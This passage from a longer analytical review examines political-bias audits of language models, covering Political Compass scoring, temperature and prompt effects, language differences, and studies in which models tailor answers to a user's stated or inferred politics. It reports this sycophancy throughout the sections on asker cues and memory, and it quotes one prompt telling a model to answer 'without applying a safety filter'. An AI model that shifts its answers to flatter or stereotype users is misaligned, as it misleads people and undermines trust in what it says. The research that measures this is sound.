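For each model, persona and precision level, Debevc and colleagues ran 300 versions of the test, which they chose by Latin hypercube sampling. Roughly, this method starts with a table that has a row for each version and a column for each feature. The language column contains every language about 21 times, the symbols column contains each of the four styles 75 times, and so on. After each column is shuffled separately, each row describes one version of the test.

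Plain random draws would also be unbiased, but they could easily give one language 14 rows and another 29. Latin hypercube sampling covers each feature's settings evenly, but it can't cover their combinations well. Each of the 56 pairings of a language with an arrangement of the answer options gets about five rows, and adding the instruction wording leaves about one row for each of 280 triples. The design therefore estimates the average effect of each feature well, but it would probably miss an instruction that fails only in Slovenian with the options reversed. Debevc and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

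In most of the audit, the researchers ended each prompt just before the answer symbol and read off the probability that the model gave to each of the four symbols, instead of having it write an answer. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 100% and used them to average the PCT weights. If a model puts 60% on an answer worth 0 points and 40% on one worth −1, it scores −0.4, whereas an audit that sampled one answer would record either 0 or −1. This method removes sampling noise and takes little compute. About 2.7 million readings took the equivalent of 40 hours on one AI chip.

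However, this method hides refusals. If a model would almost certainly reply that it has no political opinions, and puts only 3% of its probability on the four symbols, the method rescales that 3% and scores it like any other answer. This forces a choice more strictly than any prompt can. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which an auditor can't always get for a commercial chatbot.

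### What 372 questionnaires revealed about the scoring

The makers of the PCT don't publish their scoring rule. To recover it, Debevc and colleagues filled in the web questionnaire 372 times with random answers and recorded the coordinates it returned. If the score is a weighted sum, each axis has at most 187 unknowns (three per proposition, plus a constant), so a few hundred completed questionnaires are enough to estimate them. They fitted the weights on 322 of the questionnaires and predicted the scores of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Rounding scores to two decimal places would by itself produce an error close to that, so the recovered rule is almost certainly correct.

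The weights confirmed the split of 18 economic and 43 social propositions in the formula that Motoki and colleagues used. The remaining proposition, about whether a free market requires restrictions on monopolies, does not affect the score. Debevc and colleagues checked this by changing the answer by hand on the website, and the score stayed the same. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) had counted 17 economic and 45 social propositions. The two counts also differ on one other proposition, which Debevc and colleagues classify as economic.

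The propositions have very unequal weights. Going from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, but the social score by only 0.47. Both axes are 20 points long, but the economic axis has only 18 propositions and the social axis has 43, so each economic proposition has to count for more (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47 both come to about 20).

This makes the economic score noisier than the social score. Random answers would give economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, compared with about 1.2 for social scores. About a third of those economic scores would be more than two points from the centre. So a score of −2 from a single run is weak evidence that a model is even responding to the propositions, let alone that it is left-wing.

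### Why a small model can look centrist

Some models prefer whichever option comes first, and others prefer a particular letter. To cancel out both habits, Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements of the options:

| Arrangement | Option listed first | Option marked "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Options reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly agree |
| Letters reversed | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree |
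| Both reversed | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first option, or always picks "A", strongly disagrees in half of the arrangements and strongly agrees in the other half. Its average score is at the centre of the compass, and so is that of a model that guesses at random. Averaging over the arrangements is a good way to keep formatting habits from looking like political views, but it means that a score near (0, 0) could come from a moderate model or from one that ignores the propositions.

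The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, stayed near the centre with every persona. To find out why, Debevc and colleagues took the likeliest answer to each proposition and checked which way it pointed. By chance, half of the answers should point left and half should point libertarian. These are the results without a persona:

| Model | Economic answers pointing left | Social answers pointing libertarian |
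|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 69% |

Gemma 3 1B was exactly at chance. On the economic propositions, it chose one of the two "strongly" options 79% of the time, but these strong answers cancelled out.

The larger models landed mostly in the left-libertarian quadrant, and the table shows that this reflects a fairly consistent tendency across propositions. But even in Gemma 3 27B, nearly three in ten economic answers leaned right.

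Personas can also distinguish a moderate model from one that ignores the content of the propositions. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist, so its answers must have depended on that content. Answering as a centrist mostly made Gemma 3 27B's answers milder without changing their direction. Its share of "strongly" answers on the economic propositions fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left, compared with 71% without the persona.

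All this complicates comparisons between small and large models. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, *Multilingual Political Views* found that larger models moved further towards the libertarian left and also had more pairs of languages with significantly different scores. At least part of this trend could come from larger models being able to do the task, because a small model whose answers don't depend on the propositions would look neutral and consistent in every language. The results therefore don't by themselves show that scale makes models more ideological and less consistent.

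I would also be careful with the −2.73, because it doesn't represent any particular user's experience. It averages over 14 languages, so English makes up only about 7% of it, and over some odd introductions, including one that told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter".

### What a habit of agreeing does to the score

Rearranging the options doesn't correct for a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads. That tendency can shift the model's score because the PCT's propositions are unevenly split between the two sides. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded all 62 by hand and found 36 that take the right-wing or authoritarian side, 20 that take the left-wing or libertarian side, and 6 that take neither. Among the social propositions, the split was 25 to 10. They calculate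 that a model that agreed with everything would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about +0.26, towards the right, on a simplified scale from −2 to +2 that weights every proposition equally.

Debevc and colleagues give an authoritarian score of +4.36 for strongly disagreeing with every item, which implies that agreeing with every item should push the score towards libertarian.

The sign of that +4.36 is almost certainly wrong. Because "agree" has a weight of zero in Motoki and colleagues' formula, a model that always agrees gets just the constants, +0.38 on the economic axis and +2.41 on the social axis, which is an authoritarian score. The reconstructed weights also give an authoritarian score for agreement. There are 31 social propositions on the authoritarian side and 12 on the libertarian side, a difference of 19. Each moves the score by about 0.47 points between its extremes, or 0.235 from the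 midpoint, so the net effect is 19 × 0.235, or about 4.5. The size of the published figure is therefore about right, but it is the score of a model that always picks "strongly agree". Always picking "strongly disagree" would give a similar score on the libertarian side.

An experiment in the same paper supports this. When the introduction included an instruction to accept each statement's premise, models agreed more with several propositions, including those on racial superiority and astrology. The social score also shifted toward authoritarian in all 12 model set-ups that answered in prose.

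The error is probably only in the text. With a left-libertarian persona, 94% of Gemma 3 27B's social answers were libertarian, which would be very strange if the researchers had scored the axis in reverse.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the imbalance strengthens the case that models lean left, because a tendency to agree would have shifted their scores to the right. This holds for models that tend to agree, but for a model that tends to disagree, the imbalance would exaggerate a libertarian lean. The economic axis is less affected because its items are evenly split.

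The table above corrects for both habits. Debevc and colleagues calculated the share of libertarian answers separately for the 31 authoritarian propositions and the 12 libertarian ones, then averaged the two shares. A model that disagreed with everything would get 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%, so constant disagreement can't explain Gemma 3 27B's 70%.

### Two sources of variation

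A model's score can vary because the model is torn between answers to the same prompt, or because it answers differently when the prompt changes. Write *C* for the score on one axis and *s* for the version of the test. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(*C*) = E_*s*[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var_*s*(E[*C* | *s*])

The first term is how much the score would vary if the model answered the same version of the test repeatedly, averaged over all versions. Debevc and colleagues call it response entropy, although it is a variance. The second term, which they call prompt sensitivity, is how much the model's average score varies between versions. They divide it into a part for each feature and a remainder that no single feature explains.

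Repeating nearly the same prompt, as Motoki and colleagues did 100 times, mostly averages away the first kind of variation.

### Temperature zero hides uncertainty

Temperature affects both terms. Take a single proposition that scores +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, and two equally reasonable wordings of the question. At temperature 1, the model agrees 55% of the time under the first wording and 45% under the second. Lowering the temperature has this effect:

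| Temperature | Agrees, first wording | Agrees, second wording | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At temperature zero, the first wording produces firm agreement and the second produces firm disagreement, so all of the model's uncertainty appears as a difference between wordings.

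The total stays constant here because the two wordings fall on opposite sides of 50%. If the model agreed 90% of the time under one wording and 80% under the other, it would always agree under both at temperature zero, and the variation would disappear. A real questionnaire contains both kinds of proposition, so the effect on the total has to be measured.

Debevc and colleagues recalculated their results at temperatures from 0 to 2 for the four largest models. As the temperature fell, response entropy shrank and prompt sensitivity grew, while the total stayed roughly flat. The effect was strong in the Qwen models and weak in the Gemma models, whose results were almost the same at zero as at higher temperatures. This is probably because Gemma already puts most of its probability on one answer, so a lower temperature can't concentrate it much further.

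In earlier work, Röttger and colleagues measured the effect of rewording at temperature zero, where a slight change in a near-tie can completely reverse the answer. Some of the large shifts they found might have been smaller if they had averaged repeated answers at temperature 1.

Debevc and colleagues recommend temperature 1, partly because they say it "maximizes the recoverable ideological signal", but their results contradict this. They define the signal as the spread between personas' average scores, which falls steadily as the temperature rises and so is greatest at zero. A better argument for temperature 1 is that it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a near-tie between answers still appears as one in the samples.

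### Do generation settings barely matter?

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) concluded in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that generation settings have minimal effect on PCT scores. They tested compressed versions of four small open models, from the Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 families. They ran the test 80 times on each model, once for every combination of ten prompt wordings and two values each of temperature, top-k and number of beams. Top-k limits the choice to the *k* likeliest words, and the number of beams is how many candidate continuations the software keeps while it searches for the best one.

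They then used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the scatter within each group. Temperature had no significant effect on either axis for any model, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.97. The number of beams had a significant effect for Falcon on both axes and, according to the paper's table, for Llama 3 on the social axis. Prompt wording significantly changed all four models' economic scores, but only Gemma's social scores.

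This doesn't conflict with Debevc and colleagues' findings, because Kamal and colleagues tested whether temperature changes the average score. In the example above, the average over both wordings is zero at every temperature, so their test would miss the rise in prompt sensitivity from 0.01 to 1. To detect it, they would have needed to check whether the wordings' scores were further apart at the lower temperature.

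Their evidence about temperature is also weaker than the p-values suggest. When they repeated the experiment with another political quiz, 8 Values, the average scores for Falcon and Mistral were identical at the two temperatures, to within computer rounding error. The same was true when they changed top-k. Random sampling would almost never produce that. The most likely explanation is that the software was picking words without sampling, and so ignored both settings. If so, the experiment did not test the effect of temperature on those two models.

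Other studies support the narrower claim that temperature has little effect on averages. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel asked six leading models 500 survey questions, each four times at temperature 1 and once at 0. The models usually gave the same answer all four times, and the main results were nearly the same at 0. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the models' average agreement with human participants only from 0.542 to 0.540. Neither comparison shows whether the models were more sensitive to rewording at 0.

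The choice of temperature probably won't change an audit's main result if the audit averages over many wordings. With a single wording it could, and the auditor is least likely to notice this at temperature zero.

### How much the language matters

Language was one of the largest influences on the scores. Debevc and colleagues report that it often shifted them by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, measured as the standard deviation across the 14 languages. The gap between the two most extreme languages is larger, and would be about 3.4 standard deviations, or roughly 1.7 to 2.7 points, if the language effects follow a bell curve.

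The shifts didn't follow an obvious pattern. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German did, so a shortage of training text in the smaller languages doesn't seem to explain the shifts. The personas also kept roughly the same positions relative to one another in every language. Debevc and colleagues take this to mean that the models apply one broadly shared political map, which translation and word choice shift a little. That seems more plausible than the models having a separate set of political views for each language, though the audit doesn't test this directly.

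The effect of translating a questionnaire is hard to separate from the effect of rewording it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the PCT in English, Spanish and French by machine-translating each version into German and back. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English with the official wording, but this difference disappeared with the new wording. In English, the new wording moved four of the five models 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, as much as many of the differences between languages. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions, so wording may not be the only cause.

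The effect of language also depended on the questionnaire. On the Political Coordinates Test from the website IDRlabs, scores still varied by language, but GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right in Spanish, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen-2.5 moved left. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five European languages. That study used 239 statements from voting advice applications and kept only the six of 15 models that gave robust answers. Some of the language effects in other audits may therefore come from models that would have changed their answers after any rewording.

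Small differences between languages are also hard to measure with only 62 propositions. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports an average stance of −1.10 in English (95% confidence interval −2.07 to −0.04) and −0.15 in French (−1.11 to 0.79). These intervals are too wide to establish a typical shift of half a point between languages. Comparing the answers to each proposition across languages, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did, is usually more precise because both languages share the same propositions.

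### Choosing at once or writing first

People rarely ask a chatbot for a single letter, so Debevc and colleagues ran a second experiment, in English only. The model first wrote a reply to the proposition in its own words. The researchers then asked it which of the four options matched that reply and read off the probabilities as before. When the reply stated a clear position, the chosen option matched it 95% of the time, though only 75% of the time for Gemma 3 1B.

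When models wrote first instead of choosing directly, their average score moved 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards libertarian. This result is suggestive at best, because only 12 versions of the prompt per model were the same in both experiments, and the confidence intervals include zero once they allow for differences between models.

The Qwen models can "think", or write out their reasoning before they reply. With thinking on, their scores were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than with direct choice, but this comparison used the same 12 prompts. In a much larger comparison of Qwen with thinking on and off, scores with thinking on were only 0.33 points further left (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.56), and there was no clear social shift. Thinking alone therefore can't explain most of the 1.91 points.

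Scores were also more consistent with thinking. Across 24 combinations of model and persona, the typical spread between versions of the prompt fell by 44% for social scores and 15% for economic scores. The average scores moved too, so the smaller spread isn't just a more precise measurement of the same position. The two modes also used different temperatures (0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without) and different length limits, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

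The direction of these shifts doesn't generalise. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for essays, most of the economic answers that changed moved to the right, whereas here prose moved the scores to the left or not at all. The two studies used different models and different writing tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A single correction factor from multiple choice to prose would have the wrong sign in one of the studies, so an auditor who wants to know what users read has to test the kind of writing those users request.

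## Telling the model who is asking

The personas in the previous section assigned the model a role. An asker cue instead describes the user, for example "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Most political audits include no asker cue, and auditors usually treat a prompt without one as neutral.

An anonymous questionnaire may not be neutral, because language models tend to adjust their answers to what the prompt reveals about the user. Researchers call this sycophancy and usually attribute it to training on human ratings, since raters tend to prefer answers they agree with. A model trained this way might also respond to an anonymous questionnaire as if it came from the kind of person who usually sends one, and its measured lean would then partly reflect that presumed person. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 by keeping the questions fixed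 and changing only the asker.

### The same questions from different askers

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each answered the PCT, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's Political Typology quiz, and about 1,550 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a recurring survey of US adults. Törnberg and Schimmel then asked all the PCT and Typology questions, plus the 500 panel questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans, under six conditions. In one, the prompt gave no cue about the asker. In the others, the asker was a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a researcher at a progressive think tank, a researcher at a conservative one, or a university researcher auditing AI. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

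The panel questions have no official left-right score, so Törnberg and Schimmel compared each model's answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Their measure was the Wasserstein distance: the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into another, counting how many answers move and how many steps each one takes. Suppose a question about gun laws has four options, from much stricter (1) to much looser (4), and the survey found these answers:

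| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A model picks option 2. To make all the Democrats match it, 50% of them have to move one step from option 1, 15% one step from option 3, and 5% two steps from option 4. That comes to 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75 steps. For the Republicans the sum is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.20. The largest possible distance on this question is three steps, and dividing by three puts both results on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the distances for every answer the model could give:

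| Model's answer | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | Democrats |
| Option 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Democrats |
| Option 3 | 0.45 | 0.27 | Republicans |
| Option 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | Republicans |

No single answer can have zero distance from Democrats' answers, because Democrats disagree among themselves. The human answers in the experiment date from 2017 to 2021, so "closer to Democrats" means closer to the Democrats of those years.

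Without a cue, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Across the full set of panel questions the lean was mild, with 57% to 63% of answers closer to Democrats. On the 500 most divisive questions, the asker made a very large difference:

| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| No cue | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

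When the asker was presented as a university researcher, results stayed within five points of those without a cue. On the PCT, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 to +2, GPT-5 went from −1.07 without a cue to +0.47 when the asker was presented as a conservative. Five of the six models ended up right of centre with the conservative asker, but GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50. None of the ten rewordings that Röttger and colleagues tried had moved a model out of the left-libertarian quadrant, so changing the asker's identity can affect results much more than rewording the prompt.

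### How lopsided is the effect?

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one. They got this figure by dividing the average fall in the distance to Republicans under the conservative cue (0.081) by the average fall in the distance to Democrats under the progressive cue (0.010).

The "eight times" ratio depends on the choice of scoring rule, although the conservative cue has the larger effect on every measure. In the gun-law example, a model that switches from option 2 to option 1 for a progressive has moved left, but its distance to Democrats is still 0.25, so the measure records no movement. Dividing by a number close to zero also makes the ratio unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the distance to Democrats under the progressive cue didn't change to three decimal places. Their statistical model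 of the individual answers, which uses the distance to Democrats for both cues, gives a ratio of about 13. Measured by the share of answers closer to Democrats, the conservative cue produced a shift of 28 to 62 points and the progressive cue a shift of 10 to 17, which is a ratio of roughly three.

Even the smaller ratio may mostly reflect a ceiling. A model that starts at about 73% can rise by only 27 points but can fall by 73. Taking the midpoints of the published ranges, the progressive cue used up about 58% of the available room and the conservative cue about 61%. (Midpoints of ranges aren't averages, so this is a rough calculation.)

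Törnberg and Schimmel consider a ceiling a natural explanation. They add that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), and they take this as a sign of accommodation rather than fixed ideology. But any process that brings all the models to similar conservative answers would produce that correlation, since a model that starts further left has further to go. With only six models, a correlation of 0.80 is just short of significance at the 5% level.

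Other experiments fit the ceiling account fairly well. In *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024), a study of German party positions, ChatGPT-3.5 started with a milder left lean. Telling the model that the user was the conservative leader Friedrich Merz raised its agreement with his party by 8.7 percentage points, and the equivalent cue for a Green leader raised agreement with the Greens by 9.5. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) did find a lopsided effect, in AI agents that search for sources. A memory identifying the user as a Republican moved the first three cited sources 0.12 points to the right, while a Democratic memory moved them only 0.035 points to the left. The paper suggests the same explanation, that the sources already leaned left.

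The small number of models also limits the significance test for the lopsidedness. Törnberg and Schimmel asked how often chance would produce so large an average difference if the direction in each model were a coin toss. With six models, there are 64 possible combinations of directions, and all six agree in two of them, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/64, or 0.031, which is what they report. Treating each model as one observation is cautious, but OpenAI made two of the six. If those two counted as one, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/32, or 0.063, which misses the usual threshold. The shifts are large enough that this hardly matters for these six models, but it limits what the test can establish about others.

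### Whom does the model take the auditor to be?

The paper's title claims that ordinary audits, which contain no cue, already "capture sycophancy to the inferred auditor". This is a stronger claim than that cues change answers. The lopsided shifts can't establish it, because a model with a left-leaning default and no assumptions about the asker would also have little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel therefore asked the models directly which answer the person asking wanted to hear. They used the 30 most divisive panel questions, and each model then gave its own answer. With no cue about who was asking, the models named the Democratic answer as the wanted one 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87% of the time when the asker was progressive and 19% when the asker was conservative. When the models described the anonymous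 asker in their own words, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most mentioned the multiple-choice format as the clue.

This is the best evidence for the claim, but it has another possible explanation. A model with no information about the asker might name the answer it treats as correct, so a left-leaning model would name the Democratic one. The guess would then follow from the lean instead of causing it. Each reply contains both the guess and the model's own answer, so it would help to examine the questions on which the two differ. Similarly, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers to a user it had no information about were most like its answers to left-leaning users, which could come from an assumption about the user or from the model's default.

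Two other results in the paper count against the strong version of the claim. The models rated the anonymous asker's politics at 3.9 on average, on a scale where 1 is very liberal, 7 is very conservative and 4 is the midpoint. That describes a centrist. Törnberg and Schimmel also replaced the anonymous asker with people who shouldn't seem academic or partisan. If the default lean were mainly a response to a presumed liberal academic, it should have shrunk a lot. These are the average changes in the distance to Democrats on the 30 questions, where a plus sign means further away:

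| Asker | Change from no cue |
|---|---|
| Student doing civics homework | −0.008 |
| Retiree filling in a mailed survey | +0.032 |
| "Ordinary American" answering a survey | +0.035 |
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

Telling the model that the asker was a retiree or an ordinary American had, on average, about 7% of the effect of saying the asker was a conservative. GPT-5 accounts for more than half of each of those two averages. When the asker was an ordinary American, GPT-5's distance to Democrats rose from 0.172 to 0.315, while three of the other five models changed by 0.02 or less. So the presumed asker may matter for GPT-5, but it seems to explain little of the default lean in most of the models.

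None of these askers provides a neutral baseline, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. "Ordinary American" may sound slightly conservative, and a prompt with no description still looks like a survey. Without a neutral asker, an auditor can't isolate the model's own position by subtracting sycophancy from the audit score, but can still report the score for each kind of asker. Averaging the midpoints for the two partisan askers gives about 59% of answers closer to Democrats, compared with about 73% for the anonymous one. Which figure is more useful depends on who will use the model and how much they reveal about themselves.

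### An audience or a role

A cue that begins "As a conservative Republican" looks a lot like a request to write in that character, so the models may have been role-playing rather than adjusting to an audience. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation, citing the 75% figure and the correlation between default lean and rightward shift. Neither supports their argument much, since a model playing a conservative would also move further if it started further left.

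The think-tank conditions are better evidence. "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" names a conservative institution but doesn't sound like a request to answer as a conservative. It still shifted the models' answers to the right, though less than the explicit cue did.

Batzner and colleagues tested the distinction between audience and role directly. They gave models 418 statements from German voting advice applications, with a description of a party's leader in parliament. In one version the user was the politician ("I am …"), and in the other the model was ("You are …"). If models treated an audience differently from a role, the second version should have produced a much larger shift. These are ChatGPT-3.5's rates of agreement with the politician's own party, from the 2024 version of the study:

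| Politician's party | No persona | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| CDU-CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

The two versions produced broadly similar shifts, but not identical ones. The gaps of about four points for the Left and the CDU-CSU are several times the usual variation between runs, and they go in opposite directions. The later version of the paper *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) argues that "sycophancy" is the wrong word for this and prefers "persona-based steerability", meaning a systematic shift towards the known positions of whichever persona the prompt describes. The size of the shift also varied widely between models.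 A CDU-CSU persona raised agreement with that party by over 24% in GPT-4o but by little more than 2% in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Their objection to the word is reasonable. Sycophancy implies flattery, and a questionnaire can't show whether anyone would feel flattered. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a short review, found that none of the studies it examined had measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic answers. But the experiment is a limited test of how models treat ordinary users, because it relies on famous politicians with published positions on every statement. Similar shifts in the two versions also don't prove that the same process caused both. The name makes little difference to an auditor, because the score changes with the asker either way.

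A user's political label and stated opinion can also shift a model's answers in different directions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for short commentaries on news items. The prompts labelled the user with a political type, gave the user's opinion, did both or did neither. Three AI graders scored each commentary from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Every model moved towards the position it associated with that label, by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The models that responded most to labels tended to respond least to opinions (rank correlation −0.76).

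When a user labelled "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved almost 7 points to the right. Agreeing with the opinion would have moved them left, so they seem to have applied a stereotype of the group. Llama 3.3 70B responded strongly to opinions and much less to labels. The prompt may have inflated the effect of labels, since it told the model that it was writing for a user whose background followed, which invites tailoring. The exact scores are also uncertain, because the AI graders agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.63 in a check of 100 responses). Still, a single measure of "sycophancy" would probably mix agreement with a user's opinion and stereotyping based on the user's label.

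Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, removed the instruction-like wording. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems, the user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT sided with every kind of user, and Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude answered 35% of the strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without adopting their views. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems took the same position with everyone.

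These differences are hard to explain as plain instruction-following, since the small talk contained no instruction. They also cast doubt on a general rule that models accommodate conservatives more than liberals. Törnberg and Schimmel found that pattern in all six of their models, but they forced the models to choose a lettered answer. In a conversation, a model can also decline to take a side, and Timoneda found that the user's politics sometimes affected whether the model answered at all.

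### Real accounts with memory on and off

Most users don't state their party before asking a question, but ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations and may infer a user's politics from them. Researchers at Princeton tested the effect of this memory just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, and reported preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

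Asking twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between runs. They measured how much answers differed between the two settings and subtracted how much answers differed within the same setting. Two AI graders, from Anthropic and OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

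Answers from different settings differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than answers from the same setting, or about 0.1 points on the graders' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party, which was significant at the 5% level. The graders found an outright endorsement in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project attributes the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised, since it found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

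This is tiny compared with the effect of an explicit cue. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is less than 2% of the length of the graders' scale, while GPT-5 moved nearly 40% of the length of the PCT's scale. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but different units wouldn't close a gap that large.

Part of the reason is that a memory may contain nothing about politics. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 US students and asked two models to infer each student's political views. According to the students, GPT-4.1 Mini was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of them and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Supplying the conversations made the models' political explanations match the students' views more closely only when the model could infer those views, and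 the improvement was a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

But this can't be the main reason. If ChatGPT knew the politics of only half the Princeton participants, and memory had no effect on the other half, the average shift among those it did know would still be just 0.20 standard deviations. The questions probably matter more. Törnberg and Schimmel chose the 500 survey questions with the largest partisan gaps and required a single-letter answer, so moving one step along the options could switch an answer from one party's side to the other's. A question about where the Ohio Senate candidates stand on corruption has a largely factual answer, and a long reply can shift slightly in emphasis without changing sides. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* supports this explanation, because its memories stated the user's party outright and still had only a modest effect. The effect of the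 Republican memory was equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers.

The Princeton comparison may also understate how much ChatGPT personalises its answers. Even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and records of past use, so the baseline wasn't an anonymous user.

The Algorithms+Elections Project warns that its numbers may change as it refines the method and the data. Of its two main findings, the shift towards the user's party is less secure (p below 0.05) than the overall difference (p below 0.001). MIT researchers studying the same question told the New York Times that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias, as Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. The average shift of 0.10 could come from a small shift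 for everyone or a large one for a few users about whose politics ChatGPT has a lot of information. Comparing users whose saved memories mention politics with those whose memories don't would help distinguish these possibilities.

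## Thirty questions, three studies, different verdicts

Chatbots normally answer political questions in sentences, so someone has to decide which way each answer points before an auditor can report a lean. In 2025 and 2026, three audits gave language models what appears to be the same set of 30 political questions. A sample of the American public judged the answers in one audit, a newspaper reporter in another, and a pair of AI graders in the third. All three audits found more lean to the left than to the right, but they disagreed about how much. GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-wing answers 80% of the time by one count and 15.8% by another.

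### Ten thousand judges

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University ran the first of these audits in 2025. Harrison reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) that Hall objects to political quizzes because they don't mimic how people use chatbots. The three researchers instead asked 24 models from eight companies about subjects such as school vouchers, transgender rights and birthright citizenship. One question was whether the United States should abolish or keep the death penalty.

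They then showed the answers to a representative sample of Americans, asked whether each answer was slanted and in which direction, and averaged the replies (Hall, 2025, *AI's Political Architecture*). Respondents compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*). The 10,007 respondents made 18 judgements each, for a total of 180,126, or about 250 for every combination of model and topic.

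Comparing two texts is easier than placing one on a scale, but a comparison only shows which is further left. If every model leaned left, their ranking would look the same as if they were centred on neutral. The audit therefore depends on the direct question about slant to set the midpoint, so neutral means whatever the respondents, on average, regard as unslanted.

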